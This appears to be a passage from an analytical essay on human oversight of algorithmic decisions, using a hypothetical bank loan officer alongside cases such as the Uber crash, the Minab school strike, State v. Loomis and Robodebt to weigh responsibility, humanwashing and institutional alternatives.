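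An involved interaction has more than one real query, possibly with no fixed limit. The system might ask whether the missed payments have a common cause, use the answer to ask for the dates of the hospital stay, and then recalculate the score. In mathematical terms, an endpoint action is a many-one reduction, which queries the oracle once and returns its answer, while an involved interaction is a Turing reduction, which can keep querying and computing. A machine that may ask more questions can still solve any problem it could solve with one final question, so involved interaction lets the same human help solve the widest range of problems. Chiodo and colleagues want regulators to encourage it.

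The classification has a weakness that matters for accountability. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the lenders in the SCHUFA case slipped from endpoint action into trivial monitoring by simply passing on the credit score. But their definition of a real query depends on which answers are possible, not the ones people usually give. A lender that always follows the score could still have answered differently, so by their definition its setup remains an endpoint action. The model can show whether a design gives officers a say, but to know whether they use it, the bank needs evidence of what they do.

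The mathematics also does not account for time and fatigue, so Chiodo and colleagues add five categories of failure. They drew these partly from ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups, where developers repeatedly dismissed problems as human error and therefore not their responsibility. They apply the categories to a March 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel.

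| Where the failure lies | In the Uber crash | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The software repeatedly misclassified the pedestrian | The score treats illness like carelessness |
| Process and workflow | The driver got a warning 0.2 seconds before impact | The officer has 30 seconds per file |
| Human–machine interface | The setup allowed the driver to watch a video | The hospital letter is behind a tab |
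| Human | The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone | The officer is tired and trusts the score too much |
| Outside circumstances | The tests took place in a poor safety culture | Competition pushes the bank to cut staff |

The driver bore criminal liability for the crash. An attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without any warning, so it would be wrong to call the driver blameless. But Elish notes that the modified Volvo had built-in safety features that would probably have stopped it in time, but they did not work while Uber's software was driving. The driver had no part in that design decision.

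### Is clear responsibility worth having?

Chiodo and colleagues claim that there is an unavoidable trade-off between attributing responsibility and explaining a decision. In an endpoint action, the human's contribution is easy to identify because one person gave one final answer, but everything before that answer may be a black box. An involved interaction is easier to explain, since each question reveals something about what the system is doing. But each answer changes the next question, and each question can change how the officer sees the case. If the applicant is wrongly refused, it may be impossible to tell which step caused the error.

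"Unavoidable" seems too strong. If the officer gave three yes-or-no answers, the bank could rerun the system with all eight combinations and see which answers affected the result. Twenty answers would have more than a million combinations, and no rerun could show how the officer would have replied to questions the system never asked. The problem is real for long exchanges, but a short exchange with good records could be easier to explain and reasonably easy to attribute.

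A clear final action can also be misleading, because the person who acted last may not have had the most control. An officer with 30 seconds per file is convenient to blame because their single click is easy to attribute.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Responsibility can be hard to establish even when humans remain involved, as a much graver case shows. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children.

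The campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. It used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled command and intelligence software. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people could have worked in parallel and some review could have taken place before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, still describes the time available for review as exceedingly small.

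US officials have confirmed American involvement in the strike to several news organisations, which attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, gives more detail. The US had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts had noticed the change by 2019, but they recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

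The same reports describe a disagreement about whose job it was to catch the mistake. Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. Staff may have relied on a check that Palantir never considered part of its job, in which case neither side was looking for old records.

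An investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. There is therefore no official public account of what Maven showed its users, how long anyone reviewed this target or who approved it. As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

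If the press reports are accurate, the targeting process at Minab failed the tracking condition because it responded to an old record and not to what was there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this condition with a military system that must detect whether children are present at a target. A person who approved the Minab strike using only the old record would have made the same mistake, so learning that person's name would explain little.

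Whether anyone met the tracing condition depends on facts the Pentagon has not released. The disagreement between Central Command staff and Palantir resembles the gap between commanders and programmers. But a senior officer may have known that Maven did not reliably catch old records and relied on it anyway. That officer would be a much better candidate for blame than someone who had only moments to approve a target.

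The case also doesn't show that people would have avoided the mistake without AI. O'Connor compares it with an incident in 1988, when the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. No AI was involved, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides.

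### Someone to question and someone to pay

Defenders of named reviewers can reply that a name still helps the victim. An applicant who knows which officer handled the file can question that officer and may be able to call them as a witness in court. The officer can say whether they opened the hospital letter, how much time they had and what happened to colleagues who overrode the score. If the bank can say only that "the system" refused the loan, the applicant may not know how to start challenging the refusal.

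This is a good reason to record who reviewed a decision, but a much weaker reason to penalize the officer who did. Part of accountability is explaining, and the officer needs very little control over a decision to explain what they saw and did.

Liability deters better when it falls on whoever can fix the problem. Suppose a bank with two officers wrongly refuses 300 people a year, and a court would award each of them €2,000. Six more officers would cost €360,000 a year and prevent 200 of those refusals. If the bank has to pay the damages, hiring them saves it €400,000 a year, which is more than they cost. If the officers have to pay, each owes €300,000 a year, which they almost certainly don't have. The applicants go uncompensated, and the bank saves nothing by hiring more officers.

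Holding the organisation liable also has a weakness, because few victims may sue. If only one in ten sues, the bank pays €60,000 in damages. Hiring six more officers would reduce that by just €40,000, so it would be cheaper for the bank to keep refusing people wrongly. A named reviewer could help, since the officer's evidence might enable more applicants to prove their claims against the bank.

The vendor may also be partly at fault, in which case the damages may need to be divided. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about mesothelioma, a deadly cancer that asbestos can cause. Some victims had worked for several employers, and nobody could establish whose asbestos had caused the disease. The courts held employers liable if they had materially increased the risk, and sometimes divided the damages in proportion to how long each had exposed the worker. The Compensation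 Act 2006 then allowed victims to claim the full amount from one employer, which could seek contributions from the others.

A similar rule would let the refused applicant claim full damages from the bank, which could then pursue the vendor for its share. Dividing the cost would be harder than in the asbestos cases, because years of exposure can be measured, while there is no obvious way to compare understaffing with a badly designed score. But the applicant wouldn't have to wait for the two companies to settle that.

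Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the bank to assign competent overseers, but the Act does not directly regulate liability, as Corrêa and colleagues explain. Being the assigned overseer therefore doesn't by itself make the officer liable for a wrongful refusal.

Even if the bank has to compensate the applicant, it can still discipline an officer who read the letter and refused the loan out of spite. Telling that officer apart from one who never had time to read the letter requires a record of how long the file was open and which documents the officer viewed. A record of 30 seconds and an unopened letter would largely clear the officer and count against the bank, so the bank has a reason not to keep such records unless someone requires it to.

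## When human involvement lends approval to a flawed system

A bank can truthfully say that an officer reviewed the application, even if it keeps no record that the review took 30 seconds or that the letter went unopened. The applicant and the regulator may have no other information about the review. If they take the bank's statement as a sign of careful review, they are less likely to criticize the scoring system, even though the officer did not protect the applicant from its score.

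### Apparent and actual involvement

In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish whether a human is in the loop from whether a human appears to be. They count someone as in the loop if that person has meaningful influence over particular cases after a machine has sorted them. The software's designers don't count. This gives four combinations, each of which could occur at the bank.

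| Combination | What the applicant sees | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest humanity | A refusal signed by an officer | The officer read the file and could have approved the loan |
| Skeuomorphic humanity | A refusal signed by an officer | The score settled the matter and the officer cannot change it |
| Faux automation | An app that announces an automatic refusal | A contract worker read the file and decided |
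| Full automation | An app that announces an automatic refusal | The software decided |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that has outlived its function, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. In one of the paper's examples, a clerk at a vehicle registration office turns someone away for bringing a digital insurance card instead of a paper one. The clerk has no authority to make an exception and so is only part of the interface.

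Skeuomorphic humanity, in which a person only appears to make the decision, wastes the applicant's effort. Someone who believes the officer decided may phone twice, post the hospital letter and miss the deadline for a formal complaint, which might have reached a person with the power to help. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues add that it also weakens public debate, because people who think officers decide on loans have no reason to discuss whether software should.

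Faux automation misdirects complaints. If a hurried contract worker misreads a payslip, an applicant who thinks software read it will blame the algorithm and may demand a human reviewer. The applicant may also reveal more than they would if they knew a person was reading. Users of Expensify, an app for expense claims, were dismayed to learn in 2017 that human workers were transcribing their receipts.

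The other two combinations are honest, but they can still be unfair. A bank that openly automates its refusals may refuse the wrong people, though applicants who object at least know that the decision was automated.

The paper acknowledges that real cases don't always fit one category, because human involvement comes in degrees. Green counts rubber-stamping as skeuomorphic humanity, which seems right for an officer who is formally allowed to override the score but never has time to find a reason to.

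### How an oversight rule can protect the system

Green's argument that oversight policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems has four steps:

1. Oversight rules assume that people can correct an algorithm's errors and biases.
2. People mostly can't.
3. The rules still make a disputed system acceptable, because they allow it on condition that a human reviews its output.
4. Officials and the public then look less closely at whether the system is fit for use at all.

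Experiments on reviewers broadly support the second step, though the child welfare screeners in Allegheny County are an exception. For the third step, Green cites laws and the way agencies defend their tools. Washington State lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain cases if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion". The two descriptions are compatible, but together they let the agency credit the algorithm for good results while holding the human responsible for bad ones.

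An example of the fourth step comes from Detroit, where police arrested a man after a false face match. The police chief blamed a poor investigation and said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Such cases show that the fourth step can happen, but not how often. The rule's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose that, out of 1,000 reliable applicants, officers working alone would wrongly refuse 60, the system alone would refuse 100, and the system with a hurried officer would refuse 95. If the bank would have automated its lending anyway, the officer prevents five wrongful refusals. But if public opposition would have stopped the system, and the promise of an officer overcame that opposition, the promise leads to 35 more wrongful refusals. Green's argument is strongest in the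 second situation.

Green also objects to policies that call for frequent overrides. He argues that if nobody trusts an algorithm without them, or if it ignores something essential, the agency should improve it, add what is missing, or stop using it. This is convincing when a score is often wrong or leaves out something common. It is less convincing for rare circumstances, because no bank can list in advance every event that might explain three missed payments. A score that is right for 990 applicants in 1,000 may be worth using and still need a person to review the other ten.

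### State v. Loomis

Green's main legal example is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk on all three scales, and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The trial judge nevertheless cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. The sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

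Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret, that the score described a group instead of him, and that it improperly took account of gender. The court rejected all three arguments but took several concerns about COMPAS seriously. Wisconsin's corrections department had chosen the tool for statewide use in 2012, but by 2016 the state had not completed a study of how well it predicted reoffending there. An analysis of Florida data had found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than it did white defendants, though the company disputed this.

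The court required a written warning about these problems in every sentencing report that included a score, and it expected judges to use their discretion. It could have kept the scores out of sentencing until someone had tested them in Wisconsin. The ruling is an example of Green's third step, because it let the state keep using the tool without that test and left judges to bear its absence in mind.

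The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge said afterwards that it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and judges have no reason to look at it if it may not change any.

The contradiction is less strict than that, because the court required other factors to support the sentence independently, and the same facts can support more than one outcome. Suppose an offender's record would justify reporting to a supervisor either monthly or weekly. The court allowed scores to inform such conditions, so a high score could move the judge from monthly to weekly, and the record would still support the result. But nobody reading the judge's reasons could tell that the score had changed the outcome. The safeguard depends on judges knowing what influenced them, and Green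 cites evidence that algorithms often change how people make decisions without their noticing.

Two justices who agreed with the result saw part of the problem. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The court had refused a brief from the company that made the tool, then repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Abrahamson would have required trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. A trial judge with a list of warnings would probably struggle to do this well if the state's highest court could not find out how the score worked.

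The case doesn't show that the score lengthened Loomis's sentence. His lawyer conceded that the defence would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge hadn't referred to COMPAS. The ruling matters more for later defendants, whose judges may give COMPAS scores more weight than they realise.

### Do people accept a decision more when a human takes part?

The public may be as easy to reassure as the court was. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. People generally regard machine judgments as less fair than human ones. Adding a human reviewer eliminated this gap, even when the reviewer gave the case minimal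 scrutiny.

Public trust is not reliable evidence of good oversight. A bank could gain trust by having a human reviewer while paying for almost no actual review.

Familiarity may be part of the explanation. Karpa and Gritsenko's *Feeling the Algorithm* studied attitudes to digital border systems through interviews and two survey experiments with 3,000 UK residents. It found that people favour familiar arrangements regardless of their content. Border control is very different from lending, but an officer's signature on a letter is also familiar.

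Other recent experiments mostly find that human involvement makes decisions seem fairer or more legitimate. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, tested 264 people and concluded that full automation undermines the perceived fairness of legal decisions. Hillo, Vento and Erkkilä (2025), in *Algorithmic governance*, asked 842 top-level Finnish administrators and 3,245 citizens about automated decisions in child protection. Human discretion and transparency about the algorithm both made the decisions seem more legitimate, and the effects were larger among administrators, the kind of people who might introduce such a system, than among citizens.

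In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) studied the effect of adding AI to a human decision by asking 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. People saw decisions by humans alone as slightly more legitimate in how they took account of citizens, but the researchers detected no difference in the perceived legitimacy of the procedure or the results. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that people judge a human with an algorithm much as they judge a human alone.

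The human decision-maker's profile can also affect how fair a decision seems. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people and then tested 223 others, varying the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of the data. Only the profile affected how capable, well-meaning and honest the decision-maker seemed, and how capable and honest they seemed in turn affected how fair people found the decision. A bank could therefore make its decisions seem fairer by describing its officer as a senior credit specialist, without giving the officer any more time per file.

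*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites earlier research in which people saw a procedure as fairer when they could contest the decision, but human oversight had no detectable effect. If that result is typical, the prospect of a second chance, which people tend to associate with a human, may be what reassures them.

*Power in the Loop*, a study presented in August 2026, found that human involvement made decisions under China's Health Code seem less legitimate. The Health Code combined algorithmic risk assessment with officials' discretion during the Covid-19 pandemic. Respondents judged a decision to quarantine them when they were confident that they posed no risk. They were less likely to call the decision reasonable when officials took part than when it came from a big-data model alone. The effect remained after the researchers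 accounted for trust in local and central government.

Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration were especially likely to prefer full automation, while Communist Party members were more likely to see human involvement as legitimate. The study suggests that the disadvantaged groups expected officials to discriminate against them and Party members expected to benefit from officials' flexibility.

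Authoritarian rule may not be the whole explanation. These respondents believed the decision was wrong, so a human who took part had seen the case and failed to correct it. People in a democracy might resent an official for that more than they resent a machine, too. A study of China alone can't separate the two explanations. Fear could also play a part, if criticising a local official felt safer than criticising a national system.

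In the American experiments, adding a reviewer closed the gap in ratings between the algorithm and a human judge for White and conservative participants, but only narrowed it for Black liberals, who still had some doubts about the algorithm. The Chinese minorities, by contrast, trusted the machine more than the official.

### Humanwashing or honest weakness

Chen and colleagues warn that people's indifference to the depth of review raises the risk of "human-washing". *Humanwashing* compares this practice to greenwashing. A company describes its system as favorably as possible and leaves out uncomfortable facts.

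The paper attributes some of the confusion to the word "loop". In engineering, a control loop carries an operator's instructions back to the machine, but decision systems such as credit scoring have no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. A bank that advertises a human in the loop suggests that its officer has control, although the officer may only be receiving information. "Human-centred" can be a convenient label too. *Visions of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Vicsek and Tóth, 2023) describes it as a term that appeared in order to defend AI against criticism.

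*Humanwashing* argues that if a human takes part in a decision but has no evident effect on it, the claim of a human in the loop is probably humanwashing. To check for this, it proposes surveying reviewers about how often they override the system, and observing them at work to learn what they can see and when they can intervene.

These are the right things to measure, but they would not distinguish a dishonest bank from an honest one whose reviewers are bad at the job, since reviewers at both might almost never change a refusal. Humanwashing, like greenwashing, is an accusation of dishonesty, so the evidence must also include what the bank knew about its reviewers and what it told people about them.

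Suppose two banks each plant 100 faulty files among the ordinary ones, and at both banks the officers catch 12. The first bank reports the figure to its regulator, gives officers more time and stops describing the review as a safeguard until the figure improves. The second drops the test and keeps promising that "a human reviews every decision". Oversight was equally weak at both banks when tested, but only the second is humanwashing, even though its promise is literally true.

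A third bank never runs the test. It may sincerely believe in its officers, at least for a while. But sincerity is a poor excuse if the bank has advertised their work for three years without checking it, particularly if the officers have complained that they don't have time to read the files.

The wording of a bank's claim about human review is also evidence. A bank can truthfully say that "a human reviews every decision" even if each review is a 30-second glance, but "our officers catch about half of the errors we plant" would be false if they caught far fewer. Vague wording doesn't prove bad faith, since plenty of honest advertising is vague, but a bank with good figures has every reason to publish them.

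A missed letter does the refused applicant the same harm at all three banks, whatever their motives. But those motives matter to a regulator, who might give the first bank time to improve and fine the second for misleading its customers.

### What a weak reviewer can still be good for

A defender of human involvement can accept most of this and still want to keep the officer. Even an officer who catches few errors might encourage people to appeal, slow hasty use of the system, and preserve a practice that the bank or a later law can strengthen. But the officer's presence alone is not enough to produce any of these benefits.

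Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 people. Twenty of them would complain to an anonymous system and 40 to a named officer, and a proper review would correct half of the refusals they complain about. If the officer can reopen a file, or pass it to someone who can, naming the officer raises the number of corrected refusals from ten to 20. If the officer has no such power and nobody else reviews the complaints, the bank corrects no refusals and 40 people have wasted their time. Naming an officer could also reduce complaints, because people who think a human has already considered their case may see less reason to object. The experiments on perceived fairness make this a serious possibility.

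The officer slows the system down only if the review takes time. At 30 seconds a file, one officer can review 960 refusals in an eight-hour day, so a bank that wants to refuse 9,600 people a day needs ten officers. At six minutes a file it needs 120, and it might hesitate to expand so quickly. Longer reviews may also delay applicants who would have been approved.

The hope that oversight will improve later is reasonable up to a point. A bank that still employs loan officers can give them more time, better information and more authority, which is much easier than rebuilding a department it has closed. Green expects that research can improve oversight somewhat, but he doubts that it can do enough, partly because judging whether an algorithm's prediction is right can be harder than making a prediction oneself. The bank also has little reason to pay for a longer review if customers and regulators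 are already satisfied with a 30-second one.

The bank may even keep the officer to prepare for a later move to full automation. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note that the appearance of human involvement can make this transition easier, and they accept that as a reason to maintain the appearance in the short to medium term. This could be harmless if the software is good and the bank is open about its plans, but it would not preserve a practice of human involvement that anyone could later strengthen.

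Whether the defence works depends on why people accepted the system. Suppose a regulator knows that officers catch only 12 of every 100 errors, but approves the system because the score is accurate and applicants have a working appeal. The bank can then fairly defend the officer's post as a small extra protection. But if the regulator approved an inaccurate score only because it believed officers would catch most of the errors, the same defence excuses a bad system. The regulator was relying on officers to catch errors, not to encourage appeals or slow things down, and they miss 88 of every 100.

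## Better oversight and institutional alternatives

If a regulator learns that a bank's officers miss 88 of every 100 errors, it can require the bank to give them more time, better information and real authority. Alternatively, it can stop relying on the officers and require the bank to justify its lending in some other way.

### What an effective overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, assumes that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. On this account, effective oversight requires an overseer to have causal power (being able to prevent the harm), epistemic access (knowing when to act), self-control (being in a fit state to act) and fitting intentions (wanting to act).

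A loan officer has causal power if approving a low-scoring applicant leads to a loan. An officer whose manager cancels nearly every override has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Time pressure can also remove causal power, for example if the software sends each refusal automatically after 30 seconds.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation. The officer has to know that the score ignores people's reasons for missing payments and see the hospital letter. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output but doesn't mention its input. An officer might understand what a score of 540 means without ever learning that it is partly based on a stranger's debt.

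Self-control is harder to judge from the bank's records. Almost any officer's attention wanders after 100 dull files, even if the officer is willing and well informed. Months without visible mistakes can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness.

For a loan officer, fitting intentions means wanting to protect applicants from wrongful refusals. A bonus for low default rates works against this, because the officer loses money on a bad loan but not on a wrongful refusal. A similar problem arose in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. According to EDPS, many employees passed the notices on without proper review, even though in theory they had the power and understanding to override the system. EDPS attributes this partly to performance targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

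Sterz and colleagues also treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility. If the bank doesn't give the officer the letter or the time to read it, the officer can't protect the applicant and isn't to blame for failing to. This supports the case against using officers as moral crumple zones.

The conditions are more useful for locating a fault than for certifying that oversight works. They require "sufficient" power and knowledge, but Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much is sufficient, because it depends on the context. An officer might have the letter, six minutes, full authority and good intentions, and still catch only half of the wrongful refusals, and we couldn't tell from the four conditions whether that is enough. The conditions also describe one person at a time, so a bank could give every officer everything they need to judge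 a file and still have nobody who would notice that it approves 60 percent of men and 48 percent of women.

### Practical repairs and how well they work

The EDPS paper that lists flawed assumptions about oversight also recommends ways to improve it. EDPS wants organisations to give overseers stable contracts, fair pay and enough time for each review, and to ensure that nobody suffers for overriding the system. Training should include cases where the system failed, because research has found that direct experience of failures can reduce automation bias. For credit scoring, EDPS also sees advantages in models simple enough for an officer to follow, such as decision trees.

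Other measures change how officers work through a file. An officer can record a judgment before seeing the score, or a second officer can check the first. In a sequential check, the second officer sees the first one's decision. In a parallel check, neither sees the other's, so the first opinion can't influence the second. Adding a second review is expensive. A bank with 600 low-scoring applications a day, at six minutes each, needs eight officers for one review and 15 for two.

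Reviewing only a sample would take much less staff time. One officer could handle a tenth of the files, but the other 540 applicants would get no review, and in the EU any refusals among them would be automated decisions that need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR. The EDPS adds that sampling finds mistakes only after the decisions have taken effect. Sampling is better suited to measuring how the system performs as a whole, including patterns that can't be seen in any single file.

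The EDPS also wants regular external audits of how overseers behave. One audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That figure is hard to interpret by itself. If the system was wrong in 5 percent of cases, perfect reviewers would have agreed with it 95 percent of the time, but so would reviewers who overrode one case in 20 at random.

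Auditors can learn more from planted errors. At airports, Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. A bank that copied this would need to plant many files. If its officers catch 40 out of 100, their true detection rate is probably between 30 and 50 percent, but if they catch eight out of 20, it could be from about 20 to 60 percent.

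*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews several experiments on making people think before they accept a recommendation, and the results are mixed. In one-off decisions, withholding the recommendation or asking people to commit to a judgment first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three such measures failed in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with a sample of 373, particularly among people less inclined to effortful thinking. In five other studies, with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. That is probably true of a note to an officer such as "three missed payments, letter on page four", but probably not of a chart of 30 weighted factors.

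*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which users often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. The trial by Qazi and colleagues is more encouraging, since its warnings raised physicians' scores by 7.6 percentage points.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked what overseers want. In four workshops, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. Loan officers might prefer this too, but this approach would fail an applicant whose score is far below the cut-off because of a hospital stay.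 The workshops are good evidence of what keeps overseers motivated, which matters for self-control and fitting intentions, but not of how many errors they catch.

These repairs mainly make outcomes fairer, and they make it more reasonable to hold an officer accountable. They do little to justify the bank's right to decide. A bank can also adopt them without getting meaningful oversight. For example, an officer who has to enter an opinion before seeing the score, and has 30 seconds to do it, can enter "refuse" every time. EDPS accepts that even good oversight can't fix an inherently flawed system, and suggests public evaluation and approval before an organisation uses a system.

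### Approval before use

Green argues that human oversight rules lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms. He proposes "institutional oversight", under which a government agency can't use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions until it has justified the algorithm in writing and won public approval.

In the written report, the agency must justify using an algorithm in the decision at all. Green rejects some uses immediately, including police facial recognition, because greater accuracy would not make them just. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and its code, training data and development are transparent. The agency needs stronger evidence when the stakes are higher.

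If a decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, humans should decide alone. If it requires little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should make most of the decision, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. In the remaining cases, humans decide by default, and the agency can add the algorithm only if research shows it improves their decisions.

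The report must also include evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as the agency plans. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the staff who would use the algorithm. After adopting it, the agency would keep monitoring how staff respond to it, including whether their overrides differ by race.

The agency then publishes the report, and the public or a democratically accountable body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish reports on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss them at a public meeting and get the City Council's approval. For state and federal agencies, he suggests something like the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains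 how the final rule responds to them.

A financial regulator could run a similar process for banks. Predicting repayment is close to a pure prediction problem, so Green's scheme would let banks decide most small loans using a trustworthy score, and the applicant who was in hospital might never meet a loan officer. Someone could object that this applicant proves lending requires discretion. The scheme would bring that disagreement into the open before a bank refused anyone a loan, though it wouldn't resolve it.

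This proposal does more for legitimacy than training officers better, because the people the system will assess have some say in whether it is used. It also helps with accountability, because managers who have stated in a public report that their officers can catch errors will find it harder to blame an officer who misses one. The main drawback is delay. If a new score would prevent 40 wrongful refusals a month, a nine-month review leaves 360 people without loans they should have had.

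An organisation could still game the process by testing fresh volunteers for an hour, then giving its own staff 30 seconds per file. A majority might also approve a system that harms a minority. Most of the evidence for institutional oversight only shows that the usual kind of oversight fails. In 2022, Green found no policy that required agencies to test people and an algorithm together before using the algorithm, so the complete process had no track record.

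### Checks on the overseers

The people who check a system may also be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes designing oversight on that assumption. He borrows the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who observed that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, through measures such as fixed terms of office and independent courts.

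Laux separates first-degree overseers, who can affect a decision before it is final, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. The loan officer is a first-degree overseer, and an auditor or an appeals panel is a second-degree one. These roles require different skills. The officer has to understand lending, while an auditor may need enough statistics to find bias across thousands of files. Their incentives can also differ. For example, an auditor who wants the bank to hire them again next year has a reason to be lenient.

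He sets out six principles. Organisations should justify both the AI system and the way they oversee it, ideally with tests of the overseers' performance. Auditors should rotate, groups should make important decisions, and no oversight body should have too much power. People should be able to appeal or go to court when oversight fails. The public should know how the oversight works, including whether the human's involvement is real.

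These principles can conflict. Rotation makes it harder for a company to win over its auditors, but new auditors know less about the system. For group decisions, Laux notes that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgments, so he would add a third.

Adding a third person can reduce errors considerably. The officer who turned 100 errors in 1,000 outputs into 105 caught 40 percent of the wrong outputs but overturned 5 percent of the right ones. If three such officers judge each case independently and the majority decides, the panel catches only 35 percent of the wrong outputs but overturns just 0.7 percent of the right ones, because two officers rarely make the same mistaken override. It corrects 35 errors and adds six or seven, which leaves about 71.

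The bank would pay for three times as many reviews. The calculation also fails if the officers' mistakes are not independent. Officers who all trust the same score will tend to make the same mistakes, and Laux warns that groups can amplify their members' errors. Three officers who all put the bank's interests first would not correct one another either. EDPS recommends Laux's six principles but cautions that they may not work where an organisation's own norms are biased.

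Institutionalised distrust mainly serves accountability, since it gives someone outside the original decision the power to question it. Laux writes primarily about public bodies but thinks the principles can also be relevant to private companies. But a company could evade them by rotating among three friendly auditors. His argument is theoretical. He expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives but is much less sure about their effect on competence, which he expects rotation to reduce.

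### A right to a well-calibrated score

Huq, who rejects a general right to a human decision, tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry performance standards. He leaves the right's due process, privacy and equality requirements for later work.

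Calibration has a narrower meaning in statistics, where a score is calibrated if its predictions match what happens. Suppose a bank's system gives 1,000 people a 12 percent chance of default. If about 120 of them default, the score is calibrated for the group as a whole. But suppose 500 of them are recent migrants, of whom 30 default, and the other 500 are local people, of whom 90 default. The migrants' actual default rate is 6 percent, half the predicted rate, and the local people's is 18 percent. A bank that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10 percent would turn away all the migrants, although their actual rate is well below its limit. A right to calibration within each group would give the migrants a strong complaint.

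Even a score that is calibrated within each group can produce more errors for one group than another. For example, a bank might score 1,000 applicants in each of two districts. In the first, 200 applicants have a 30 percent risk of default and 800 have a 5 percent risk. In the second, where employers closed, 500 have a 30 percent risk and 500 have a 5 percent risk. All the risk estimates are correct, and the bank refuses everyone with a 30 percent risk.

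| District | Applicants who would repay | Of these, refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First district | 900 | 140 | 16% |
| District where employers closed | 825 | 350 | 42% |

Reliable applicants in the second district are more than twice as likely to be refused, and better calibration can't change that. Someone has to decide whether the bank may accept this difference, and that question is as much moral as technical.

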